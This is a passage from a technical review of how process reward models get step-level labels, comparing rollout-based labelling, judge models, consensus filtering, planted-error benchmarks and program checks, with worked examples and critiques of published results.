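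Suppose the first error in an eight-step solution is at step 3. The algorithm tests the prefix ending at step 4, which fails, then the one ending at step 2, which succeeds, and then the one ending at step 3, which fails. At 8 rollouts per test, this takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing every prefix. In general, with k rollouts per test and M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of k × M.

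The search is valid only if every sound prefix produces at least one success and every faulty prefix produces none. Luo and colleagues state this assumption as "no false positives or negatives". If the error is at step 3 but one of the eight rollouts from step 4 repairs it, the algorithm moves to steps 5 to 8 and can no longer find the error. Conversely, if the error is at step 7 but all eight rollouts from the sound prefix at step 4 fail because the problem is hard, the algorithm will place the error in one of the first four steps. Labelling every prefix might reveal this mistake, since a success at step 5 or 6 would contradict the failure at step 4, but binary search never tests those prefixes.

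Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer. The completer can most easily repair errors on easy questions, and it is most likely to fail from a correct prefix on hard ones.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts and searches the unsuccessful ones for further errors. It gives priority to a rollout that went wrong from a promising prefix, using the score

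0.5^(1 − step value) × 0.9^(length in tokens / 500).

A 500-token rollout scores 0.76 if the step value was 0.75 and 0.54 if it was 0.25. The idea resembles Lightman and colleagues' use of convincing wrong answers. The algorithm adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited.

With the same computing budget, the algorithm produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. Binary search accounts for a factor of about four in this 75-fold gain, because the algorithm aims to divide a solution into 16 pieces, and searching them takes four tests instead of 16. Most of the rest presumably comes from reusing rollouts, so many of the labels belong to overlapping solutions of the same problem. The 15 million labels therefore contain less information than the same number of independent labels would.

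Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.5 million of the labels and used it to weight a vote among 64 solutions per problem. With this weighted vote, Google's Gemini Pro got 69.4% on 500 MATH problems, up from 51% for single solutions. But an unweighted majority vote got 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K added 0.4 points.

### Why the label measures value and not truth

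Consider two steps that each have a step value of 0.10. One is false, but the completer notices and repairs it in 10% of its rollouts. The other is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^N,

which is 0.57 for eight rollouts. The false step therefore passes with probability 0.57, and the sound one fails with probability 0.43. More rollouts change both figures, but they do not help to tell the steps apart.

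| Rollouts | False step passes | Sound step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With 64 rollouts, the sound step almost always gets the right label and the false step almost always gets the wrong one. Requiring at least a quarter of a prefix's rollouts to succeed would reverse this, because both steps would fail in a large sample. No rule that uses only the number of successes can separate the steps, because that number has the same distribution for both.

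In practice, labels from sampled continuations often place the first error too early or too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four open models as completers on ProcessBench, sampled eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step with no successful rollout to the annotators' first error. On problems that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to be too early. Most mistakes by the strongest completer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, were late labels on problems it usually solved, because it could recover from the first error until more errors had accumulated. The late labels were usually only a few steps off.

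In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. They tested seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and between 61% and 67% of the hard labels matched the human ones. The largest completer scored 63.1%, compared with 66.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the correct prefixes, but it also repairs more errors in flawed ones, so its labels are not necessarily more accurate. Xie and colleagues also found that the hard labels differed substantially from the human ones regardless of the number of rollouts.

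### Rollouts, a judge model and people compared

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team discovered these limits while building a PRM. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. They sampled eight rollouts per step, labelled each step by the hard rule, and dropped all steps after the first one labelled wrong. The resulting PRM was worse at finding errors than one trained on PRM800K, a smaller dataset, so they ran a comparison.

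They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two came from rollouts: the published Math-Shepherd data and 860,000 samples of their own. For the third, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every step of the same 860,000 solutions. The fourth was PRM800K. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, except in the last column, best-of-8, which gives the percentage of problems where the PRM's pick from eight solutions had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

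| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

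Human labels gave the best localiser with the least data, even though the PRM800K problems all come from MATH. Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and fell far behind on olympiad problems. The comparison between rollout labels and judge labels is the cleanest because both were applied to the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, which Lightman and colleagues chose for their convincing mistakes, and that selection may explain part of the human labels' advantage. PRM800K and ProcessBench also both rely on a person's judgement of the first error, so the human labels' definition of an error was closer to the test's.

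The separate accuracies on faulty and correct solutions help explain the fall on hard problems. The PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels passed 91.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, of which the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1%. The first PRM appears to have learned to predict step value, which leads it to give sound steps low scores whenever a problem is hard. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem. It passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors in the faulty ones.

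Solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer test more directly whether a PRM has learned to predict a step's correctness or its value. An error in such a solution cannot have a step value of zero, since the solution shows that recovery is possible. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the four problem sources, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located 3.8% of these errors, and the one trained on PRM800K located 38.2%.

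### Drift towards the final answer

The ranking is different in the best-of-8 column, where the team's rollout labels come first and human labels third. However, the spread is only 1.6 points, and none of the four PRMs matched a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts a pick as a success if its final answer is right, so a PRM can lose points for correctly rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer.

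Zhang and colleagues think that optimising for this test pushes PRMs towards judging answers. They looked at where several published PRMs gave their lowest score in each solution. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, gave it to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so when the lowest score decides which solution to pick, these PRMs work much like ORMs.

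Step value explains this drift. Once a solution has reached its final answer, no later step can change the outcome, so the value is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For rollout-trained PRMs, using only the last step's score worked better than multiplying all the scores or taking the lowest, but the latter two methods worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

Multiplying scores makes sense when each is the probability that a step is correct, but step values all predict the same final outcome. A sound solution to a hard problem might have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their product is 0.125, although the answer is certainly right. The formula for the first error also multiplies scores, so it requires a PRM that predicts whether each step is correct.

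### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the judge. They kept a solution only if both methods gave the same location for the first error, a procedure they call consensus filtering. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

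The filter would probably remove the jacket solution, because rollouts would place its error at step 3 or 4 and a competent judge would place it at step 2. Filtering therefore removes many wrong labels, but it also removes solutions with repairable errors, where truth and value differ most. If both methods miss an error, the solution stays in the training data with a wrong label.

For its released PRMs, the team filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 61.2 of the much larger judge that helped label its data. It also located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers, so it could detect many repairable errors even if the filter had removed similar ones from its training data. Filtering may not explain the whole score, because the training set was over four times as large as the one used in the 860,000-sample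 experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how to turn counts into labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. Results got steadily worse as they raised the threshold for labeling a step correct above one success in eight. In an earlier test by Luo and colleagues, soft labels did better, classifying 70.1% of steps correctly compared with 63.3% for hard labels. But that test used a small set Luo and colleagues had made from MATH problems, while Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench, where people had judged the steps. Soft labels also keep more information about step value, which helps if the test measures value.

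### Reducing the noise

Consensus filtering depends on a large judge. Ding and colleagues instead tried to clean the labels using only information from the rollouts. Their method, SCAN, starts with the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which they call its self-confidence. When this is high, SCAN treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct and samples rollouts only for solutions with wrong answers. Ding and colleagues report that SCAN uses 6% of the computation the usual method needs.

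SCAN also softens the labels just before the apparent error, since the true error is often a step or two earlier. Suppose a completer solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch and the first step without a success is step 6. Six of the eight rollouts succeeded from step 4 and two from step 5. SCAN divides each fraction by the self-confidence:

Step 4: 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.94

Step 5: 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31

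Steps 1 to 3 keep a label of 1, and step 6 gets 0. Ordinary hard labels would have given steps 4 and 5 a full 1.

Dividing each step's value by the completer's self-confidence, the rate at which it solves the problem from scratch, can separate the two steps with a value of 0.10. If the completer solves the hard problem only 10% of the time, the sound step gets 0.10 / 0.10 = 1. The false step, on a problem with a self-confidence of 0.80, gets 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. But SCAN makes this adjustment only near the apparent error, and it already excludes problems with low self-confidence.

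A PRM trained with SCAN on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding samples from two larger completers raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues highlight an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the untrained model's score when asked to act as a judge, so the difference includes everything the model gained from training as a PRM. They also studied the noise and compared settings on ProcessBench itself, so the gain on a new benchmark might be smaller.

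Xie and colleagues dealt with repaired errors by having a small judge model check whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step in question. If it does, the rollout no longer counts as a success for that step. In the jacket example, the rollouts that go back and correct the addition would no longer count for step 2, and its value would fall to zero. A rollout that continues from $60 without comment might still count.

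With rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of labels that matched human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%, or to 71.0% with a larger judge. On hard problems, some sound steps have no successful rollouts for the judge to inspect, so it cannot correct their labels. For these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the labels, use it to score the training steps, and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold each time.

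They justify relabelling by arguing that few labels are wrong after the first stage, so a large disagreement usually indicates a bad label. But in their own check, 30.7% of the labels from the combination they used for training disagreed with the human ones, so relabelling could reinforce the PRM's own mistakes. Average F1 on ProcessBench still rose, from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling. Some of the published F1 scores do not match the accuracies printed beside them. Recalculating the averages from the accuracies gives 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, which does not change the conclusion.

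In one of their examples, the task is to find the prime factors of 10,101, and the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with the judge's corrections and to 35.8 with relabelling.

All the PRMs in the next table are based on the same 7-billion-parameter family of mathematics models.

| Labels | Samples | Average F1 | F1 on Omni-MATH | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed |
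|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 54.4% |
| SCAN, smaller set | 101,000 | 56.8 | 46.5 | 52.7% |
| SCAN, larger set | 197,000 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 53.1% |
| Judge corrections and relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 57.4 | 42.8 | 61.9% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 86.3% |
| Rollouts and judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 83.0% |

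PRMs trained on labels cleaned by either method match the average F1 of those trained on human labels. But they still reject 38% to 47% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems, while the PRM trained on PRM800K rejects 14%. Cleaning the labels makes the PRMs much better at locating errors, but does less to stop them from mistaking difficulty for error.

### Using the counts as a sign of reliability

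A prefix with one success in 16 rollouts gets the same hard label as a prefix with 15. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, used this difference to choose training data for PRMs that check reasoning about images. Their source had 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step, and only 3.6% of the steps had the label "wrong". They ranked each solution by

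(p × (1 − p) + 0.05) × R,

where p is the share of its steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of those steps. The score is highest for solutions that mix right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on many successes. If half the steps are correct with an average success rate of 0.8, the score is 0.24. If all are correct with an average of 0.95, it is 0.05.

They tested the PRMs on human labels for individual steps. For one of the two base models, training on the top 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full data and 62.9 for a random 10%. The other base model needed 25% of the data to match the full set. Choosing solutions by R alone was slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because solutions with very high success rates contain few errors to learn from.

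The result is good evidence that much of the data is redundant, but weaker evidence that a low count means a false step. In the theory behind the ranking, a "correct" label is reliable if the true success rate exceeds some threshold. The label on a sound step in a hard problem would therefore count as unreliable, just like the label on a false step that the completer occasionally repairs.

The same group, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, then trained a PRM called BetaPRM to predict how far its own scores can be trusted. For each prefix, it outputs an estimated step value, μ, and a concentration, κ, which together define a range of plausible values with standard deviation

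√(μ × (1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ at 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.22 at a concentration of 4 and 0.05 at a concentration of 99. During training, the PRM has to assign a high probability to the observed count, such as 10 successes in 16, instead of reproducing the fraction exactly.

This helped BetaPRM choose among 16 solutions. Across four base models, it picked a correct one 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than a PRM trained on soft labels. Stopping sampling once the best candidate was reliably ahead cut token use by up to 34% and also raised accuracy.

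Detection of wrong steps hardly changed. F1 was the same for one base model, rose by 0.7 and 1.2 points for two others, and fell by 0.6 for the fourth. The soft-label baseline was also weak at this task. In the group's earlier paper, ordinary hard labels had given 65.1 and 65.6 with two of the same base models, whereas BetaPRM got 61.0 and 62.9. Its reliability estimate applies to a step's value, not its correctness. Reliability could be high for a PRM's estimate that 60% of rollouts recover from step 2 of the jacket solution, without indicating that the step is false.

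### When step value is the better target

Many systems use a PRM to reach a right answer and do not need to report the false step. A search program must choose which prefixes to continue, and a sound approach is a poor choice if the model almost never completes it. On this view, the labels' dependence on the completer is useful information.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) makes the case for a reward based on the change in step value:

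progress at a step = value after the step − value before it.

Progress can also distinguish the two steps whose value is 0.10. It is zero for the sound step if the hard problem already had a value of 0.10 before it, and −0.50 for the false step if that step brought the value down from 0.60. However, each estimate of progress depends on two noisy counts. With eight rollouts from each prefix, the estimated fall of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.20, so large falls will usually show up, but small ones require many more rollouts.

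The paper argues that a separate model, the prover, should produce the rollouts, not the model that is searching or learning. The choice of prover matters because if it repaired every error or failed from every prefix, its success rate would not fall after a wrong step. In tests, searching with PRMs trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than searching with ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Because the comparison is with ORMs, it does not show that progress is a better training target than correctness.

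Other results partly support the argument. In the vote among 64 solutions, OmegaPRM's labels helped more than human ones, and the Qwen team's rollout labels had a small lead in best-of-8. But the team's released PRM, trained on labels that a judge had confirmed, beat all four experimental PRMs at both tasks. In best-of-8, it picked right answers 67.6% of the time, against 65.9% for the best of the four. More accurate step labels can therefore help with search too.

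In the jacket problem, using progress to locate the error would pick out step 3 instead of step 2, the false step. A search program could still do well, because it would resume from the prefix with the highest value. That prefix ends at step 1, so the program would discard the false addition.

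## Step labels from judge models, planted errors and checking programs

Rollout labels would almost never catch the false addition in the jacket problem. A language model that reads the step itself, or a program that checks it, could catch the error. Researchers can also put an error into a correct solution, so that they know where it is.

### Judge models

The simplest method is to give a language model a problem and a solution and ask which steps are correct. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open reasoning models on the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Sometimes the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, or kept trying new ways to check a step until it ran out of tokens. Many of these attempts ended without a usable verdict. One 14-billion-parameter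 model usually used fewer than 3,000 tokens when its verdict was right, while many of its failures used 7,000 or 8,000.

*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, gives the judge a reference solution to compare with. For each step, the judge lists the relevant parts of the reference, the problem or the rest of the solution, writes out its reasoning, and marks the step right or wrong. A step in one solution may correspond to several in the other. For example, if the reference for the jacket problem had the single line 80 × 0.75 = 60, the judge would need to compare that line with steps 1 and 2 together. About 20% of the steps in a hand-labelled sample needed a match of this kind.

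With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the labels matched human labels on 87.5% of steps in GSM8K solutions and 76.2% in MATH solutions. Rollout labels matched about as often, at 87.3% and 76.4%, but producing them took 2.3 times as many tokens on MATH. The two methods made different mistakes.

| Labels | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, simple matches | 30% | 16% |
| Rollouts, simple matches | 15% | 33% |
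| Judge, steps with several matches | 33% | 19% |
| Rollouts, steps with several matches | 13% | 49% |

The judge approved too much and the rollouts rejected too much, which helps explain why the Qwen team gained from keeping only the solutions on which the two methods agreed. But the sample was small, with 56 examples from MATH and 30 from GSM8K.

The PRMs that Rizvi and colleagues trained on the judge's labels were poor at locating errors. The better one found 16.0% of the errors in ProcessBench's MATH solutions and 14.0% of those in its Omni-MATH solutions, while a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels found 48.0% and 29.8%. Rizvi and colleagues emphasise that their PRMs recognise correct solutions about as well as the one trained on human labels, but a PRM can do this by approving almost everything. Their judges and PRMs had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

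### Writing a critique before the verdict

Most PRMs output a score directly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "generative PRM" for a model that first writes a critique of the step and then uses it to judge the step. For step 2 of the jacket solution, the model might write that a discount lowers the price, so the solver should have calculated 80 − 20, and then judge the step wrong.

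Training such a model requires many good critiques. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write four critiques for each case they took from PRM800K, and kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 289,000 of these. In a second round, they used pairs of critiques to train it to prefer the one with the right verdict over the one with the wrong verdict. To score a step, the finished model writes ten critiques and averages the probability of "yes" across them.

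| Model | OlympiadBench errors located | Correct OlympiadBench solutions passed | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the critiques | 31.0% | 94.1% | 58.0 |
| PRM with direct scores, trained on PRM800K | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, first round | 48.6% | 77.3% | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, second round | 60.2% | 67.8% | 70.4 |

She and colleagues give the direct PRM an average of 58.5, but the four scores they print for it average 56.5, so their method's gain over it is larger than they claim. The small model found almost twice as many olympiad errors as the large one that wrote its training critiques, because they had used human labels to remove critiques with wrong verdicts. But it also rejected almost a third of the correct olympiad solutions, while the direct PRM rejected an eighth.

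Khalifa and colleagues used a stricter filter for their critique-writing PRM, ThinkPRM. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote critiques that judged every step of a PRM800K solution, and the team kept only the critiques whose verdicts all matched the human labels. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels. A model that guessed eight verdicts at random would pass this filter once in 256 attempts, but it would pass R-PRM's check of a single verdict half the time. However, a judge that approves everything passes either filter whenever every step it judges is correct, and neither filter checks the reasoning in the critique.

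ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than direct PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gained over 70 F1 points from training on 1,000 critiques. That is too much to attribute to better mathematics, so much of the gain must come from learning to end with a verdict in a format the researchers could score.

In one published critique, a model checks the claim that cutting a 1-by-1-by-1 cube from the corner of a 4-by-2-by-2 block leaves its surface area at 40. The model correctly writes that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, and it approves the step. After its last verdict, it adds that a cut can sometimes change the area, then dismisses this doubt without giving a reason. A reader can't be sure that the model's verdict depended on the reasoning it wrote.

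*GenPRM* (2025) combines the written critique with code that the model uses to check the step. Running code shows whether a calculation is correct, but not whether it is the right calculation for the problem. A program that recomputed 80 + 20 would get 100 and confirm the wrong step of the jacket solution. GenPRM also takes more computation than a direct PRM, as its developers acknowledge.

R-PRM and ThinkPRM both depend on the human step labels in PRM800K to filter their critiques. Rizvi and colleagues object that these methods are supposed to produce step labels, and that such labels may not exist for other subjects. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using rollout labels where human ones are unavailable. This would bring back the problem with rollouts, since the filter would discard a critique that correctly rejected step 2 of the jacket solution and keep one that approved it. *SPARE* does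 not filter with human step labels, but it needs a reference solution for every problem and some hand-labelled examples for the prompt.

### Errors that the judge shares with the solver

A judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. A model that treats a discount as raising the price will probably accept step 2 whether it is writing the solution or judging it. *SPARE* runs this risk because the same base model writes the solutions and labels them. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may pass on its own errors, and try to reduce the risk with varied examples in the prompt.

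Asking the judge several times does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose a judge misses 20% of ordinary errors but 80% of errors based on a misconception it shares with the solver. With a majority vote over three independent verdicts, it will miss only 10% of the ordinary errors but 90% of the shared ones, and the labels will look more consistent.

Outside evidence such as a human label, a reference solution or the result of running a program can help. A judge from another model family helps only if it does not share the misconception. When a judge misses an error, it is hard to tell whether the judge shares the misconception or the error is subtle. On Hard2Verify, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to detect for GPT-5 as well as for Gemini itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare errors that a judge tends to make with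 equally difficult errors that it tends not to make.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit faults into correct solutions from PRM800K. It has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Eight categories contain planted faults. The ninth contains alternative correct solutions written by QwQ, to test whether a localiser accepts an unfamiliar method.

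The table gives scores for people and for two of the strongest models tested. The score combines F1 for correct steps with F1 for wrong steps, so it measures judgements of every step and not the exact location of the first error. Random answers would score 50.

| Planted fault | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
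| Claim that contradicts an established fact | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Rule that is valid only in another setting | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| False claim stated with great confidence | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| Missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 |
| None (alternative correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

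Song and colleagues conclude that models find redundancy and circularity especially hard to detect. Differing definitions probably explain part of this. A redundant step may be true and follow from earlier steps, so it would not count as an error under the first-error rule. Lightman and colleagues counted valid steps as correct even when they made no progress, so a PRM trained on that convention should classify as correct many of the steps that are labelled as faults in PRMBench. The low scores for missing conditions are more worrying for error localisation, because leaving out a condition can make an argument invalid.

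The researchers know where they asked GPT-4o to put each fault, but GPT-4o may not have followed the instruction. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and found just over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable. If that rate holds throughout, up to 500 cases have a doubtful edit.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, replace this check by volunteers with a symbolic prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They produce each case in five stages:

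1. They build a correct chain of reasoning from rule templates, and the prover confirms every step.
2. They choose a step and introduce an error that suits its rule.
3. The prover recomputes all later steps as if the false conclusion were true.
4. The prover tests whether the false conclusion follows from the steps before it. If it does, they discard the case.
5. They translate the correct and faulty chains into ordinary language, using the same wording for the same facts.

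In one case, the rule is that a person called London either grew up on the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. Earlier steps show that London did not grow up on the coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The faulty chain treats the rule as if London had to have done both or neither, and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound. The prover can confirm that this conclusion does not follow.

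The test in stage 4 does not cover every error. About a fifth of the 20,000 training cases contain what Chi and Wang call structural errors, such as a missing intermediate step or a circular argument, where the conclusion may still be true. In one example, the correct chain derives that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this fact to conclude that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain omits the fact about pastries and states the conclusion directly. The omitted fact follows from the information given, so the conclusion is true and the chain still reaches the right final answer. In such cases, the pipeline checks the order of the steps and labels the leap as an error, though an annotator who tolerates small gaps might accept it.

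Chi and Wang also tested how well general models locate the planted errors. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly and named the first error in 82.5% of 100 chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Much of the gap between step accuracy and first-error accuracy follows from arithmetic, though Chi and Wang see it as evidence that finding the first error is more than classifying steps. To locate an error at step 5, a model has to judge the first five steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 94.1% per step would give 74%, and 86.6% would give 49%, both lower than the models' actual first-error scores.

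### What error types add

The symbolic pipeline controls which of eleven types each error belongs to. A Llama model's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after training on 5,000 of the pipeline's cases and 19.2 after training on 20,000. The cases contain no mathematics, so some of what the model learned transferred to mathematics, although 19.2 is still a very low score.

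On logic problems, the same trained Llama model chose the best of eight solutions with an average accuracy of 0.591. Chi and Wang report 0.574 for a majority vote, but the seven scores they print for the vote average 0.609, so it is unclear whether the model beat the vote. Their Qwen model did, by 0.615 to 0.540.

These gains come from training on the whole dataset, so they do not show how much the error types contribute. Chi and Wang use the types to choose how to corrupt a step, but their PRM learns only whether each step is valid. The judge in *SPARE* can label an error as numerical or as a failure of comprehension, but the PRM trains only on the judge's right and wrong marks. To measure the types' contribution, researchers would need to train one PRM to predict the error types and another, on the same solutions, to predict only right or wrong.

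### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A natural error usually affects the steps that follow, as the false price in the jacket solution does. PRMBench cases average 13.4 steps, with the first fault near step 8, but on average only 2.1 steps are labelled wrong. Most steps after the first fault are therefore still labelled "correct". Some planted faults might be easier to notice as a result, because they clash with the sound steps around them. Chi and Wang's recomputation removes that clue, but their errors come from fixed templates, which they acknowledge may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning.

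Results on planted and natural errors can also differ. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points, but on PRMBench, where they are planted, it led by only 2. The benchmarks are scored differently, and o1-mini was tested on a shortened version of PRMBench, but the contrast suggests that success on one only weakly predicts success on the other.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on both kinds of error. The paper distinguishes the step that introduces an error (its origin) from the step where the error becomes visible. A careless reader of the jacket solution might accept $100 as the reduced price and notice a problem only at step 4, where the jacket costs more on sale than it did originally. The error would then be visible at step 4, but its origin is step 2.

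Many localisers check each step against the problem and the steps before it, and report the first one that fails. Wang and colleagues call this forward checking. Their method, PRO, also uses a judge model to check whether each step provides a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO divides that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again. When a problem remains, the judge generates up to five possible origins, tries repairing each, and selects the most plausible.

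They prove that adding the second check can reveal a problem earlier than forward checking, but the result has limited practical meaning. The proof uses a solution in which every step follows from what comes before it, but some step doesn't support the next. The first-error rule counts that solution as correct. For example, a solver might calculate a discount and then note the tax rate. Both steps are valid even though the first doesn't support the second, so flagging them would be a false alarm. The case for PRO therefore depends on how it performs with real judges, which can miss an unsupported step.

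The natural errors came from the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. For the planted errors, Wang and colleagues used 450 medical reasoning traces, 225 of which they had corrupted. The table compares PRO with a forward-checking method called GoV, using F1 scores calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge model | Natural errors: GoV | Natural errors: PRO | Planted errors: GoV | Planted errors: PRO |
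|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

PRO gained an average of about 10 points on the planted medical errors, but less than 1 on the natural arithmetic errors. A researcher who had tested it only on planted errors would have greatly overestimated its benefit for grade-school mathematics. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the results do not show that planting caused the difference. Testing natural medical errors, or planted errors in GSM8K solutions, would separate the two explanations.

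Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning length matters. On a generated arithmetic task with planted errors, PRO scored slightly below GoV at the smallest size (98.4 to 99.4) but above it at the largest (56.5 to 46.6). In long chains, more steps can separate an error from its visible consequences, and GSM8K solutions are fairly short.

With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40.0% of the planted errors in the medical traces, up from 27.6%, but passed 71.1% of the unmodified traces, down from 81.8%. Some of those rejections might be justified if the unmodified traces already contained errors.

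One corrupted trace concerns a 10-year-old boy with diabetes. The error planted at step 2 is an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 describe plausible immune mechanisms, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV chose step 5 and PRO chose step 2, the labelled step. Wang and colleagues see one error that becomes visible later. But an early claim about the cause does not obviously lead anyone to confuse insulin with furosemide, so a doctor might see two separate errors.

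### Checking steps with a program

A program that generates an arithmetic problem can also calculate every intermediate value. To label a written solution, it needs a parser to extract the numbers and operations from each line. If the program only recalculates each line, it will catch the student's false equation "1000 ÷ 8 = 25", but not the student's decision to divide a volume by an area. It will also pass all four steps of the jacket solution, since 80 + 20 does equal 100. If it instead compares each result with the expected values, it will find the error at step 2 of the jacket solution.

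The list of expected values can also make the parser mark a correct step as wrong. Someone could add the tax to the jacket's price first, giving 80 × 1.08 = 86.40, and then take 75% of that to get $64.80. Both steps are right, but $86.40 isn't on a list that assumes the discount comes first. A parser therefore works best when the task allows only one order of steps and one format.

For programming tasks, running the code can show whether the final result works. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that reveal bugs, each consisting of an input and the correct output. They run a correct program to check the output and the buggy program to see whether its output differs. This shows whether the test succeeds, but not which step of the model's reasoning was wrong.

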